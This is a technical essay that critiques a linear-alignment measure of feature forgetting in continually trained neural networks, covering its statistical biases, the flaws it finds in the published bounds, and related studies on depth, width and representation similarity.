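The CKA column is pessimistic for real layers, because a few directions usually carry most of their variance. If λᵢ is the sum of squares along principal component i, then (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² replaces p in the CKA formula, and it may be far smaller than the number of neurons. This reduction doesn't apply to R² and CCA, because their fits can scale up any direction of Y, however little variance it carries.

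### 8,192 activations and 1,000 images

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so each of Kim and colleagues' two-class tasks has 1,000. ImageNet has at most about 1,300 per class, so a five-class task has at most about 6,500. Each layer of their default residual network has 8,192 activations, which is more than the number of training images in either kind of task.

If they used all of these activations, and the rows were linearly independent, then the true D was zero at every layer, and also for the network with random weights they used for comparison. But the values they report are positive.

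The paper describes fitting a linear map only to align the weight matrices of two snapshots, for which the map was trained for 100 epochs. It doesn't give the procedure for D or mention pooling the activations or using held-out inputs. Any of these could explain the positive values, but each would change what those values mean.

Averaging each channel over its 32 × 32 positions would remove the problem by leaving only eight numbers per layer, but D would then ignore where in the image anything was. Stopping the optimiser early would give values above the true D that partly reflect how quickly the error shrank during fitting. These values might still be informative, since a random network could be slower to fit than a trained one, but they would depend on the learning rate and the number of steps. Testing T on held-out inputs would show whether it generalises, which is a different and better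 question than the one in the definition.

It is therefore unclear what quantity Kim and colleagues correlated with the drop in probe accuracy in these residual networks, though their conclusions may still be correct.

Their fully connected networks avoid the problem because they have 64, 128 or 256 neurons per layer, far fewer than the 1,000 images of a two-class task. Width still biases the comparison slightly, because by chance alone a fit using 256 neurons has an error E about 11% lower than a fit using 64.

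### Scoring the map on new inputs

The most direct remedy is to fit T on some inputs and measure its errors on others. The lookup table fails this test immediately.

Held-out scores have a bias of their own, in the opposite direction. Suppose that with unlimited data a linear map could recover a share r of the variance of X from Y. For Gaussian features and a least-squares fit to n inputs, the expected scores are approximately

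R² on the fitted inputs = r + (1 − r)·p/n,

R² on new inputs = r − (1 − r)·p/(n − p − 1).

Suppose the best linear map explains a share r = 0.8 of the variance. With 512 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the score is 0.90 on the inputs used to fit the map and 0.59 on held-out inputs. A researcher who saw only the held-out score might conclude that the later network had lost two fifths of the old representation, although about half of that apparent loss is error in estimating the map. With 10,240 inputs, the two scores are 0.81 and 0.79. Reporting both is useful because the true value usually lies between them.

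By these formulas, about twenty inputs per neuron of Y are enough to keep both biases to around 0.05, even when the two representations are unrelated. That is 5,120 inputs for a layer of 256 neurons. For a layer with 8,192 activations it is about 164,000, but CIFAR-100 has only 60,000 images. Fewer inputs are enough when the true fit is good, because both biases are proportional to 1 − r.

The worst error is harder to estimate than the average. It tends to grow with the number of held-out inputs, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusual input. A fair comparison of two layers therefore uses the same number of held-out inputs for both. The worst error can also exceed the size of X, because a badly estimated map can do worse than predicting zero.

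Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. It divides the inputs into, say, five parts and scores each part with a map fitted on the other four, so every input gets a held-out error. This takes five fits instead of one, and each fit still uses only 80% of the inputs.

### Restricting the map

Ridge regression with penalty λ gives the map B = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹YᵀX, which is unique even when the layer has more neurons than there are inputs. But a small λ still allows a nearly perfect fit to noise, so a ridge fit needs held-out inputs as well.

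The penalty also makes D depend on the scale of Y's features, which removes part of its appeal. Consider again X = (s1, s2) and Y = (s1, 0.01·s2), for which D is zero without the penalty. With λ = 0.04, which is 1% of the sum of squares of s1, the map recovers 99% of s1 but only 1% of s2, so the second feature looks lost. The error is 0.99 on all four inputs. One can choose λ by cross-validation, but Kornblith and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computation and that the resulting estimate depends on the sample size.

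Another option is to reduce the dimension of Y first, for example by keeping its k largest principal components. This lowers the chance level of R² from p/n to k/n. X can stay as it is, because its width doesn't raise the chance level. Like SVCCA's threshold, this reduction may discard a small feature that matters.

We could instead keep a random subset of neurons. Dropping neurons from Y can't lower D, because T then has fewer neurons from which to rebuild X, while dropping neurons from X can't raise D, because there are fewer neurons to rebuild.

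Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a brain region. Kang and colleagues found that this makes both CCA and CKA scores too low. With few neurons, the measured principal components are mixtures of the true ones, and the smaller components mix the most. In simulations with two identical populations, the true similarity was 1, but the observed similarity was substantially lower with about 20 neurons. They estimated how much the components had mixed and corrected for it, which brought the score back close to 1.

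Sampling can also reverse a ranking of models. In one simulation, one model matched a simulated brain's three largest components, and another matched the next three somewhat better. The second model was more similar to the brain by SVCCA on the full population. With 30 neurons and 200 inputs, the first appeared more similar, because sampling had mixed the components matched by the second model more than those matched by the first.

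In a test that used 20 of the 103 neurons recorded from visual area V2, the corrected scores were consistently higher than the raw ones. This doesn't confirm the correction, because the true similarity is unknown for these recordings. The method also assumes that the variances of the components follow a power law, and it can reliably recover only the largest components.

Missing neurons lower the measured similarity and too few inputs inflate it, but the two biases don't cancel because the size of each depends on the data.

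### Subtracting what chance would give

If the chance level is known, one can correct for it. For R², the textbook correction is adjusted R²,

1 − (1 − R²)·(n − 1)/(n − p − 1),

which averages zero for unrelated features. It requires more inputs than neurons, and it becomes very noisy as the two numbers approach each other.

CKA's bias comes from pairing each input with itself. Its numerator adds up, over all pairs of inputs, the dot product in X times the dot product in Y. For two different inputs, these products average about zero if the networks are unrelated, but for an input paired with itself, the result is a product of squared lengths, which is never negative. Debiased versions of CKA remove the contribution of these self-pairs. These corrections don't carry over to D because D is a maximum, so its chance level depends on the most extreme inputs and not on an average.

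Shuffling works for any score. Gröger and colleagues keep X fixed, put the rows of Y in a random order so that the inputs no longer correspond, and compute the score again. They repeat this 200 times and sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. The 191st of the 201 values is the threshold τ, which unrelated representations exceed at most 5% of the time. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

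(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A perfect match still scores 1. In the simulations with unrelated features, the raw scores rose with p/n, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero.

For D, where smaller values mean a closer match, τ would be the 11th smallest of the 201 values, and the calibrated score would be 1 − D/τ, or zero if D is above τ. But if T can fit anything, all the shuffled values are zero and the formula gives 0/0. Shuffling then reveals the problem but doesn't fix it, so one has to shuffle the held-out version instead. Shuffling requires 200 more fits. With least squares, these take little computation if one shuffles X instead of Y, because the slowest part of the calculation depends only on Y.

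The guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues advise restricting the shuffles when inputs come in groups. In a two-class task, two networks can match better than they do after a full shuffle just because both separate the classes. Shuffling only within each class is stricter, because it tests whether the networks agree on anything beyond the class.

The correction can change a conclusion. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that the representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow. Gröger and colleagues retested it on 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images and their captions. The ratio of neurons to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, and the upper end is about the ratio in Kim and colleagues' residual network on CIFAR-100.

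Earlier work scored each pair of models by its best-matching pair of layers. This favours deep models, because they have more pairs of layers to compare and so more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the search for the best pair in every shuffled run, using the same shuffle for all layers of a model, and compared the highest real score with the highest score from each shuffled run.

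They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the capability of the language model.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last score is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any layer width, so there was little to correct. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but that the apparent convergence of their overall geometry largely disappears after correction. "Largely" is fair, though correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are still compatible with a weaker trend. A comparison of narrow and wide networks using D could likewise show a trend that comes mostly from the ratio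 of neurons to inputs.

### Reporting a value of D

1. State the number of inputs, the number of neurons in Y after any pooling or reduction, and the rank of Y. If the rank equals the number of inputs, D on those inputs is zero and means nothing.
2. Fit T on one part of the inputs, and choose any penalty or principal components using that part only. Name the solver and say when it stopped.
3. Report the largest error on the held-out inputs divided by the size of X on the same inputs, together with the root-mean-square error and the number of held-out inputs. Give the errors on the fitted inputs too.
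4. Run the same procedure with X in place of Y. The true answer is zero, so any held-out error comes from the solver, the penalty or a shortage of inputs.
5. Run it again with shuffled inputs, within classes if there are any. If the result is the best of several layers, repeat the search in every shuffled run.
6. Halve the number of inputs used for fitting. If the held-out error changes noticeably, the comparison needs more inputs.

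## What does it predict about forgetting, and do the experiments agree?

Kim and colleagues introduced D mainly to prove results about forgetting. They derive an upper bound on D, called U, and draw three predictions from it. The loss of an old task's features grows as the network learns more tasks and then levels off. Deeper layers lose more and level off sooner. Wider networks level off later. Their experiments show all three patterns. But the theorems are about U, while most of the experiments measure the drop in a linear probe's accuracy. Only a few measure D, which is needed to connect the two.

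### Lining up the weights

In a plain ReLU network, each layer applies ReLU, written φ, to the previous layer's activations and multiplies the result by its own weight matrix. For one input of the old task, let u be the previous layer's activation vector in the earlier snapshot and v the one in the later snapshot. With weight matrices W and W′, the layer's own activation vectors are

x = Wφ(u) and y = W′φ(v).

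Assumption 1 is that some matrix T turns the later weights into the earlier ones, so that TW′ = W.

When all hidden layers have the same width, the weight matrices between them are square. If W′ is invertible, T = WW′⁻¹ satisfies W = TW′ exactly, whatever the two snapshots have learned. Random square matrices are almost always invertible, and there is no particular reason to expect training to change that. When W′ is invertible, the assumption holds automatically for these layers, and experiments on them can't support it, because an optimiser that finds T has only computed WW′⁻¹.

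Assumption 1 restricts the weights when W′ has more columns than rows. T can only recombine the rows of W′, so every row of W must lie in the space that those rows span. Suppose the first layer has one neuron and the inputs are pairs (s1, s2). If the earlier weights are (1, 0) and the later ones (0, 1), no number T turns one into the other, and D is 1. The first layer of Kim and colleagues' fully connected networks also has more columns than rows, because a CIFAR-100 image consists of 3,072 numbers and the layer has at most 256 neurons. Both snapshots receive the same image, so if TW′ = W, then Ty = x for every image and D is zero. The assumption therefore rules out forgetting in the first layer.

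Convolutional layers are also wide in this sense. Kim and colleagues flatten each kernel of their residual network into a matrix with 8 rows and either 392 or 72 columns. If the later rows pointed in random directions, a linear map could reproduce only about 2% or 11% of an earlier row's squared length. They trained T for 100 epochs and report that the squared difference between W and TW′ converged to zero for a fully connected network, a residual network and a Vision Transformer. For the wide matrices, this could be real evidence that later training stays within the span of the old filters. The result would be more convincing if the difference were given as a share of ‖W‖², because it is also small when the weights are small.

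### From the assumption to the bound

To bound D from above, it is enough to find one reasonably good map. Assumption 1 lets us choose T so that TW′ = aW, for any number a between 0 and 1. With a = 1 the map lines up the weights completely, and with a = 0 it is the zero map. The error on one input is

x − Ty = Wφ(u) − aWφ(v) = a·W(φ(u) − φ(v)) + (1 − a)·Wφ(u).

ReLU never makes a vector longer and never moves two vectors further apart. So if R is the size of the previous layer (its longest u) and d is the largest distance between u and v on any input, then

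D ≤ ‖W‖·(a·d + (1 − a)·R).

The ratio ω = d/R is the relative drift of the previous layer. To replace ‖W‖ and R by the size S of the layer itself, Kim and colleagues borrow two constants from earlier work on compressing networks:

- The layer cushion μ is the smallest number for which ‖W‖·‖φ(u)‖ ≤ μ·‖Wφ(u)‖ on every input. It compares the most that W could stretch a vector with how much it stretches the vectors it actually receives.
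- The activation contraction c is the smallest number for which ‖u‖ ≤ c·‖φ(u)‖ on every input. It measures how much length ReLU removes.

They take the largest value of each over all layers. Combining the two inequalities gives ‖W‖·R ≤ μcS, and therefore

D ≤ μcS·(aω + 1 − a).

The last step is to choose a. Kim and colleagues minimise a related sum of squares, which is easier to differentiate, and get a = 1/(1 + ω²). This gives their Theorem 1:

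D ≤ U = μ·c·S·f(ω), where f(ω) = (ω² + ω)/(ω² + 1).

The expression aω + 1 − a is linear in a, so its minimum can be found directly by checking the endpoints a = 0 and a = 1. The minimum is at a = 1 if ω is below 1 and at a = 0 if ω is above 1, so the smallest value is min(ω, 1).

Maps outside this family can't give a smaller bound. For any matrix M = TW′, the same argument gives the bound d·‖M‖ + R·‖M − W‖. By the triangle inequality, ‖M‖ + ‖M − W‖ is at least ‖W‖, so the bound is at least ‖W‖ times the smaller of d and R.

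| Relative drift ω | f(ω), as published | min(ω, 1), exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.41 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

### Two phases, and a peak that comes from the proof

Assumption 2 brings time into the bound by letting d grow in proportion to the number of later tasks, up to constant factors above and below. The upper limit on this growth comes from Guha and Lakshman, whose bound on the drift of a network's output is linear in the number of tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established the lower limit.

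If ω keeps growing, f rises to a peak and then falls slowly towards 1. Proposition 1 describes this as a forgetting phase followed by a saturation phase. Writing f as 1 + (ω − 1)/(ω² + 1) and setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at ω = 1 + √2, where f is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. The paper instead gives the height as 1 + √2/4, or about 1.35, but this error doesn't affect the rest of the paper.

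The peak itself is a larger problem because it comes from the suboptimal choice of a. The exact version rises linearly until ω = 1 and then stays flat, without overshooting, and its turning point comes at less than half the drift.

U also stops being informative before it saturates. D can never exceed S, because T may be the zero map. Both μ and c are at least 1, because W can't stretch a vector by more than ‖W‖ and ReLU can't lengthen one. So once ω reaches 1, U is at least S, and the theorem gives no tighter bound than S already does. This range of ω includes the peak and the whole saturation phase. For wide square layers with random Gaussian weights, μ is about 2 and c is about √2, so U is below S only when ω is less than about 0.3. These values may differ in trained layers, and μ may well be larger because it has to cover the worst input in the worst layer.

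It's also unclear whether a network ever reaches the peak. For ω to be 2.41, some activation vector of the later snapshot must be at least 1.41 times as long as the longest vector of the earlier one, by the triangle inequality. If activation lengths stay roughly constant, two vectors can be at most 2R apart, so ω is at most 2. Drift can grow linearly forever only if the activations also keep growing, but Kim and colleagues trained with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

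A more basic difficulty is that U can be large even when a layer has lost nothing, as the two binary features can illustrate. Suppose the previous layer has four neurons that output s1, −s1, s2 and −s2, and the next layer rebuilds (s1, s2) from them. (It needs both signs because ReLU removes negative values.) Later training swaps the neurons for s1 with those for s2, and the next layer's weights adjust, so y = x and D = 0. Assumption 1 holds, with a T that swaps the two rows. But the previous layer's vectors, which have length 2, have moved by as much as 4, so ω = 2 and f(ω) = 1.2. Since μ, c and S are all √2 here, U is about 3.39, more than twice the ceiling of 1.41.

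This happens because ω compares raw activations. D discounts harmless changes in its own layer, but U counts the same kind of change in full one layer earlier. D was introduced to avoid comparing raw activations.

### What an upper limit on speed can show

Theorem 2 concerns how soon the saturation phase begins. Kim and colleagues define Δt_sat as the number of later tasks at which U peaks, and the convergence rate as r = 1/Δt_sat.

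They need one more assumption, which they take from Guha and Lakshman. Under Assumption 3, training on one more task changes each weight matrix by at most γm^(−β) relative to its norm, where m is the width and γ and β are positive constants, so the limit shrinks as width grows. Guha and Lakshman don't prove this. They cite earlier observations and fit the constants to their own networks, which gives γ = 0.013 and β = 0.311 on rotated handwritten digits (Rotated MNIST) and γ = 2.5 and β = 0.12 on rotated pictures of clothing (Rotated Fashion MNIST).

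The proof follows the drift upward from the input. Each layer's output drifts for two reasons: its own weights have changed, and the activations it receives had already drifted. If λ is the largest factor by which any layer's weight norm has grown, the drift of layer k satisfies

ωₖ ≤ μc·(λ·ωₖ₋₁ + relative change of the weights in layer k).

The drift of the input is zero, and the weight change after Δt tasks is at most about γm^(−β)·Δt. Applying the inequality layer by layer gives

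ωₖ ≤ γm^(−β)·Δt·Σ (λμc)ⁱ/λ, with i running from 1 to k.

U peaks when the drift equals 1 + √2. Putting that value on the left and solving for 1/Δt gives Theorem 2:

r ≤ (√2 − 1)·γm^(−β)·Σ (λμc)ⁱ/λ.

The printed bound needs two corrections. The sum should stop one term earlier, because U at layer k depends on the drift of layer k − 1. The extra term makes the bound looser than necessary but does not invalidate it. The division by λ is a more serious error. Each task's weight change is relative to the norm at that time, which may already have grown by the factor λ, so adding up the changes correctly introduces another λ that cancels the division. Neither correction changes how the bound depends on depth or width.

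The theorem gives only an upper bound on r. This bound rises with k and falls with m, and Kim and colleagues conclude that layers near the output forget faster and that wide networks forget more slowly. But a higher upper bound doesn't imply a larger r, so a deeper layer could converge more slowly than a shallow one without violating the theorem.

The limit is also extremely generous. For the ninth layer of a network 1,024 neurons wide, take λ = 1 and the value of 2.8 that random weights give for μc. With the constants from Rotated MNIST, r is at most about 4, so saturation takes at least a quarter of one task. With those from Fashion MNIST, it takes at least 0.0004 of a task. Since the network can't saturate before it has seen a later task, both statements are empty. (Guha and Lakshman fitted the constants to much shallower networks, so this is only an illustration, but the sum grows exponentially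 with depth for any μc above 1.)

### Which quantity each experiment measured

The main experiments use the nine-block residual network and the two 50-task sequences from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The old task is always the first in the sequence. The table groups the results by what Kim and colleagues measured.

| Prediction | Probe loss | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then levels off | turning point at 10 later tasks on both datasets | similar trend to U in one layer | turning point at 10 (CIFAR-100) and 15 (ImageNet) |
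| Grows with the layer's size S | R² of 0.84 on ImageNet | no test | R² of 0.97 (CIFAR-100) and 0.99 (ImageNet) |
| Levels off sooner in deeper layers | yes | no test | yes |
| Levels off later in wider networks | yes, for 8, 16 and 32 channels | no test | no test |

The D column is nearly empty, although D is the quantity that the theorems bound. Its one entry comes from fully connected networks with 64, 128 and 256 neurons per layer. Kim and colleagues compared U with D in layer 5 and found that U captured the trend of D at all three widths. These networks have more images than neurons, so the map can't make D zero simply by fitting any set of features. This is the most direct test in the paper, but it can't show that U describes saturation correctly, because two quantities that both rise as a network changes will follow a similar trend. The correlations of D with the probe loss (R² of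 0.88 and 0.74) help connect the columns, but they have the problems discussed earlier.

The correlations between U and S in the last column carry almost no information. U is μcS·f(ω), where μ and c are the same for every layer. Once the drift exceeds 1, f lies between 1 and 1.21, so the ratio of U to S varies by at most 21% across layers, and a plot of U against S must be close to a straight line.

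It is also somewhat unclear what the curves of U show. Kim and colleagues subtracted the value at Δt = 0 to make the curves start at zero, but the formula already gives zero there, because a snapshot hasn't drifted from itself.

### Ten tasks, or one?

To find the turning point, Kim and colleagues fit a fourth-degree polynomial to each curve and take its first local maximum. We can test this procedure on curves whose shape we know. Suppose the loss is 0 before any later task and 1 after each of the 49 later tasks. This curve reaches its plateau after one task, but the fitted polynomial has its first local maximum at about 12 tasks. For a curve that approaches its limit exponentially and covers 63% of the distance in the first five tasks, the procedure gives a maximum at about 20 tasks, although the curve itself never stops rising.

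A reading of 10 is therefore compatible with a plateau that began almost at once. The order of the readings may still be informative, because slower curves produce later maxima, so the trends with depth and width are more credible than the number itself. But probes on the early layers lose little accuracy, and slight noise can move the maximum of a nearly flat curve a long way.

The mere fact that the curves level off only weakly supports the theory. A two-class probe's accuracy can't fall much below 50%, and D can't exceed S, so any growing loss must eventually level off.

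The level of the plateau suggests that the one Kim and colleagues observed has a different cause from the one they derived. In the proof, U flattens because a shrinks towards zero. At the peak, a is 0.15, so T predicts little more than zero for every input, as one would if the later network had kept nothing useful. In their comparison, however, the final network was much closer to the first snapshot than a random network was, so it seems to have kept something from the first task.

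### What the later tasks teach again

In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 19 tasks of five classes each, taken from a small version of ImageNet, and held out a 20th task for testing. They observed that probe accuracy on the first task stopped falling after only one or two further tasks.

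They then trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, and compared fresh probes for that task on both networks. Any advantage of the first network must come from having trained on the task. For the first task, this advantage was 23.4 percentage points immediately after training and 0.1 points by the end of the sequence, with a standard error of 0.4. The final advantages for the other tasks were similarly small, between 0.2 and 2.3 points. The apparent memory of the first task was therefore knowledge that the network could have gained from the other tasks alone.

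A randomly initialised network learns general image features, such as edges and textures, from the first task and learns them again from every later task. It quickly loses only the features specific to the first task. This explains why forgetting plateaus well short of total loss, without any theorem about drift.

It also changes the meaning of the comparison with a random network. A network trained on 49 other image tasks will resemble the first snapshot more than a random network does, even if it never saw the first task. A better control would be a network trained only on tasks 2 to 50. If its D from the first snapshot were as low as the full network's, nothing specific to the first task would have survived.

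Hess and colleagues propose measuring relative forgetting, which is the later drop in accuracy on a task divided by the rise in accuracy during training on it. For the sixth task, a probe loses fewer points than the network's own output layer, but the hidden layers look robust partly because the probe had less to gain after earlier tasks had improved the representation. As a share of the gain, both lose nearly everything. This holds for all but the first few tasks, and Kim and colleagues studied the first. Their theory doesn't distinguish between the first task and the fortieth, so repeating the measurements for later tasks would be a useful test of it.

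The specific features are worth keeping for reasons beyond the old task. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each task and trained one probe on the combined representations of all the copies. On the held-out task, this ensemble scored 36.5 points above a random network, compared with 24.9 for the ordinary network at the end of training. D can't measure either gain.

### Depth

The claim that forgetting concentrates in deep layers has better support from outside the theory than from within it. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three types of image classifier on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. CKA between the features before and after training on the second task stayed high in the lower layers and fell in the higher ones. CKA depends on the scale of features, so this result alone could be misleading.

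But they also intervened on the networks, which doesn't depend on any similarity score. When they froze the lowest layers during the second task, the network learned that task almost as well, so it hadn't needed to change them. When they reset the finished network's highest layers to their values from before the second task, accuracy on the first task recovered significantly, much more than after resetting the same number of low layers. Two standard remedies for forgetting, replaying old examples and penalising changes to the weights, also worked mainly by keeping the higher layers stable.

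Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by the proportionality of U to S. In their residual network, S and the probe loss both grow roughly linearly with depth. But a larger S doesn't always mean more forgetting, because scaling up a ReLU layer and compensating in the next one increases S without changing the accuracy of an unpenalised probe on either snapshot. The relation between size and forgetting must therefore come from the architecture and the training. Each block in a residual network adds its output to its input, which tends to make activations grow with depth whether or not the layers forget.

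Guha and Lakshman's theory also predicts that forgetting increases with depth, but their experiments agree only in part. Going from one to three layers raised forgetting on Fashion MNIST and on a set of traffic signs, but the differences on two other datasets were too small to support a conclusion. Beyond four hidden layers, forgetting fell on three of the four datasets. They attribute the drop to vanishing gradients, where the training signal fades as it passes back through many layers, so the network learned less and had less to forget.

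In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) treat each feature as a direction with a strength and distinguish three ways to lose it. The feature can fade, it can come to overlap with others, or the layers that use it can fail to adjust when its direction changes. In a toy model with known features, extra layers made fading and overlap much worse, at least when the tasks shared features but used them differently. They suggest that keeping a feature's direction requires all the layers below it to work together, whereas any one of them can weaken the feature.

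Masip and colleagues then followed features through a Vision Transformer as it learned five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10. In the penultimate layer, the important features of old tasks faded. In the two earlier layers they examined, features became stronger and overlapped less, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues had found little change in early layers. Masip and colleagues call their early-layer result tentative. It rests on one small model, trained with four random seeds, and on a tool that only approximates the network's features. If it holds up, early layers improve rather than just forgetting more slowly, which neither U nor D could show. D also stays the same as a feature fades, and changes only when the feature vanishes altogether.

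Forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are as well as on layer depth. Ramasesh and colleagues found that it was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar. Very similar tasks can share the same features, and very different ones can use separate features, provided the network represents them differently. Kim and colleagues' bound has no term for the content of the tasks, so similarity can affect it only through the drift. Under Assumption 2, the drift grows steadily whatever the next task is.

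### Width

In Theorem 2, the width appears only as the factor m^(−β). Halving this factor requires a network about 9 times as wide if β = 0.311, and about 320 times as wide if β = 0.12.

Guha and Lakshman's own experiments show returns of this kind. They trained networks with one hidden layer on five copies of a dataset, each rotated by a different angle, and increased the width from 32 to 65,536. On Rotated MNIST, the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 37.7 to 26.7 points, with no improvement over the last doubling. On Rotated Fashion MNIST, it fell only from 46.0 to 44.6. On photographs of house numbers, networks with two or three layers forgot more as they grew wider. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) reports almost no further benefit between widths of 1,000 and 10,000, and its theory implies that more training examples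 per task can bring forgetting on the training data to zero, but greater width alone can't.

All of these results concern the network's output. For hidden layers, the evidence on width is Kim and colleagues' comparison of 8, 16 and 32 channels, which concerns when the probe loss levels off, not how large it becomes. A network's loss could take longer to level off and the network could still forget as much as one whose loss levels off sooner.

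Whether width reduces forgetting depends on how one scales the network. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that wider networks forget less, but Wenger and colleagues had found that this advantage disappears with longer training. To examine this disagreement, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained residual networks of increasing width under two schemes for setting the scale of the output and the learning rate. Under the first, which corresponds to common practice, the hidden activations of a wider network move less during training, which researchers call "lazy" training. The second adjusts the scales so that activations move about as much at any width.

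Forgetting fell with width under the first scheme and not under the second. So the benefit came from the laziness that usually accompanies width, and not from having more neurons. Longer training makes networks less lazy, which would explain the result of Wenger and colleagues. (Guha and Lakshman trained for only five epochs per task.)

Assumption 3 formalizes this laziness by requiring the relative change of the weights to shrink as the network widens. The prediction that wide networks forget slowly follows more or less directly. There is no reason to expect the assumption to hold under the second scheme.

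Graldi and colleagues varied how far the activations could move and found that final accuracy across all tasks was highest at an intermediate setting, about a tenth of the way from fully lazy to the second scheme. Networks allowed less movement forgot little but learned poorly, and forgetting rose sharply when more movement was allowed. D and U measure only forgetting, so a network that learns nothing after its first task would get a perfect score.

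## Which properties of features does a linear alignment miss?

In the experiments on forgetting, a low D means only that some linear map can rebuild the old activations from the new ones. Such a map may exist even if individual neurons have changed meaning, the angles between features have shifted, or the rest of the network no longer uses what the layer contains. D can also be high when the layer still holds a feature, but in a form that no linear map can extract.

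### Neurons that mix features

When we rotate the square by 45 degrees, a neuron that responded only to color now responds equally to color and form. D is zero in both directions because T can undo the rotation, but a neuron-by-neuron explanation of the old network would no longer fit the new one.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, proposed a measure that keeps neurons apart. It treats each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its activations on the n inputs, and looks for the cheapest way to match the neurons of X with those of Y. Let aᵢ be the activations of neuron i of X and bⱼ those of neuron j of Y. If the layers have p and q neurons, each neuron of X sends out a mass of 1/p and each neuron of Y takes in 1/q. A neuron may split its mass among several partners. With Pᵢⱼ as the mass that goes from i to j,

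soft-matching distance = min over P of √(Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖²).

Matching the neurons of two layers is a standard problem in optimal transport, the theory of how to move mass most efficiently. The resulting distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. When both layers have the same width, the best plan P pairs the neurons one to one. If we also center each neuron's activations and scale them to length 1, the same plan maximises Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ(aᵢ · bⱼ), the average correlation between matched neurons.

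For the square and its turned copy, this score is 0.71, because each neuron correlates at 0.71 with its partner. Swapping two neurons would give a score of 1. The score also falls when one layer contains extra copies of a neuron. Between (s1, s2) and (s1, s1, s2) it is 0.83, because the two copies of s1 have a total mass of 2/3, and only 1/2 can come from the original.

A simpler method would pair each neuron of X with its best partner in Y and average the correlations. Under that method, s1 alone and s2 alone would both match (s1, s2) perfectly, although s1 and s2 have nothing in common. Soft matching gives 0.5 in both cases. D behaves like the simpler method here, because a linear map can always give unneeded neurons zero weight.

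In the first layer of the image classifier AlexNet, many of the 64 filters detect edges. After Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the filters, hardly any edge detectors remained. CCA, CKA, Procrustes distance and D all treat the original and rotated filters as equivalent.

To test whether neurons in deeper layers are equally special, Khosla and Williams took pairs of trained networks, rotated one network's activations by increasing amounts, and recomputed the soft-matching score each time. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers, whereas rotation would have made no systematic difference if the choice of axes were arbitrary. This held for networks with different random seeds, architectures, or training datasets. Networks therefore share their axes more than chance would explain, though the match is far from one to one. Khosla and Williams suspect that the cause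 is ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. This fits the results of Godfrey and colleagues.

Khosla and Williams also compared four image classifiers with brain scans of three visual pathways. Linear regression gave similar scores to all the models and pathways, while soft matching separated convolutional networks from transformers and gave the highest scores to the pathway that neuroscientists associate with object recognition. This result is plausible, but it doesn't validate soft matching, because nobody knows the true ranking and each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons.

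### Angles between features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each meant to represent one interpretable feature. Let F be the matrix whose columns are these directions. Cain points out that an invertible map A turns F into AF, so the dot products between directions change from FᵀF to FᵀAᵀAF. The map doesn't change how strongly each feature is active on each input.

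In the slanted parallelogram from the first example, the activations are (s1 + s2, s2), which equals s1·(1, 0) + s2·(1, 1). The two feature directions used to be at right angles, and now they are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71. D is still zero, whichever representation is mapped onto the other. But taking the dot product with the direction of s1, (1, 0), now gives s1 + s2. Recovering s1 requires the dot product with (1, −1) instead. Comparing two snapshots by the cosines between their feature directions will therefore show a change that a newly fitted linear readout would not.

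Sparse autoencoders fare slightly better, because the encoder can absorb the inverse of A and produce the same sparse code. But a newly trained autoencoder might not find that code, because training minimises the squared error in the activations. If the later snapshot outputs (s1, 0.01·s2), a dictionary without s2 misses only 0.01% of the variance, compared with 50% in the earlier snapshot. The new dictionary could easily leave out a feature that is fully preserved according to D.

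The angles between inputs change for the same reason. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Cain's invertible map changed the cosines between images by 0.05 on average, less than half as much as in the digit classifier. But the overlap between sets of nearest neighbours was still only 0.72, the same as in the digit classifier.

Cain advises using quantities that no invertible map can change, or else stating which coordinates one has chosen. Whitening, one such choice, turns the parallelogram back into a rotated square, so the two features are at right angles again. But the result depends on which inputs one has sampled, and whitening magnifies directions with little variance whether they carry a feature or noise.

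### The product of two features

Let X = s1·s2, so the earlier network has a neuron for whether the two features agree, and let Y = (s1, s2). Any linear prediction a·s1 + b·s2 takes opposite values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the target is +1 at both. At least one of the two errors is therefore 1 or more, which is the size of X, so D is at its maximum. Adding an intercept doesn't lower D.

Y nevertheless determines X completely, and a single ReLU layer can compute it:

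s1·s2 = ReLU(s1 + s2) + ReLU(−s1 − s2) − 1.

In the opposite direction, with X = (s1, s2) and Y = s1·s2, D is also at its maximum, but in this case the information is gone. D therefore can't distinguish a feature that has disappeared from one the next layer could easily compute.

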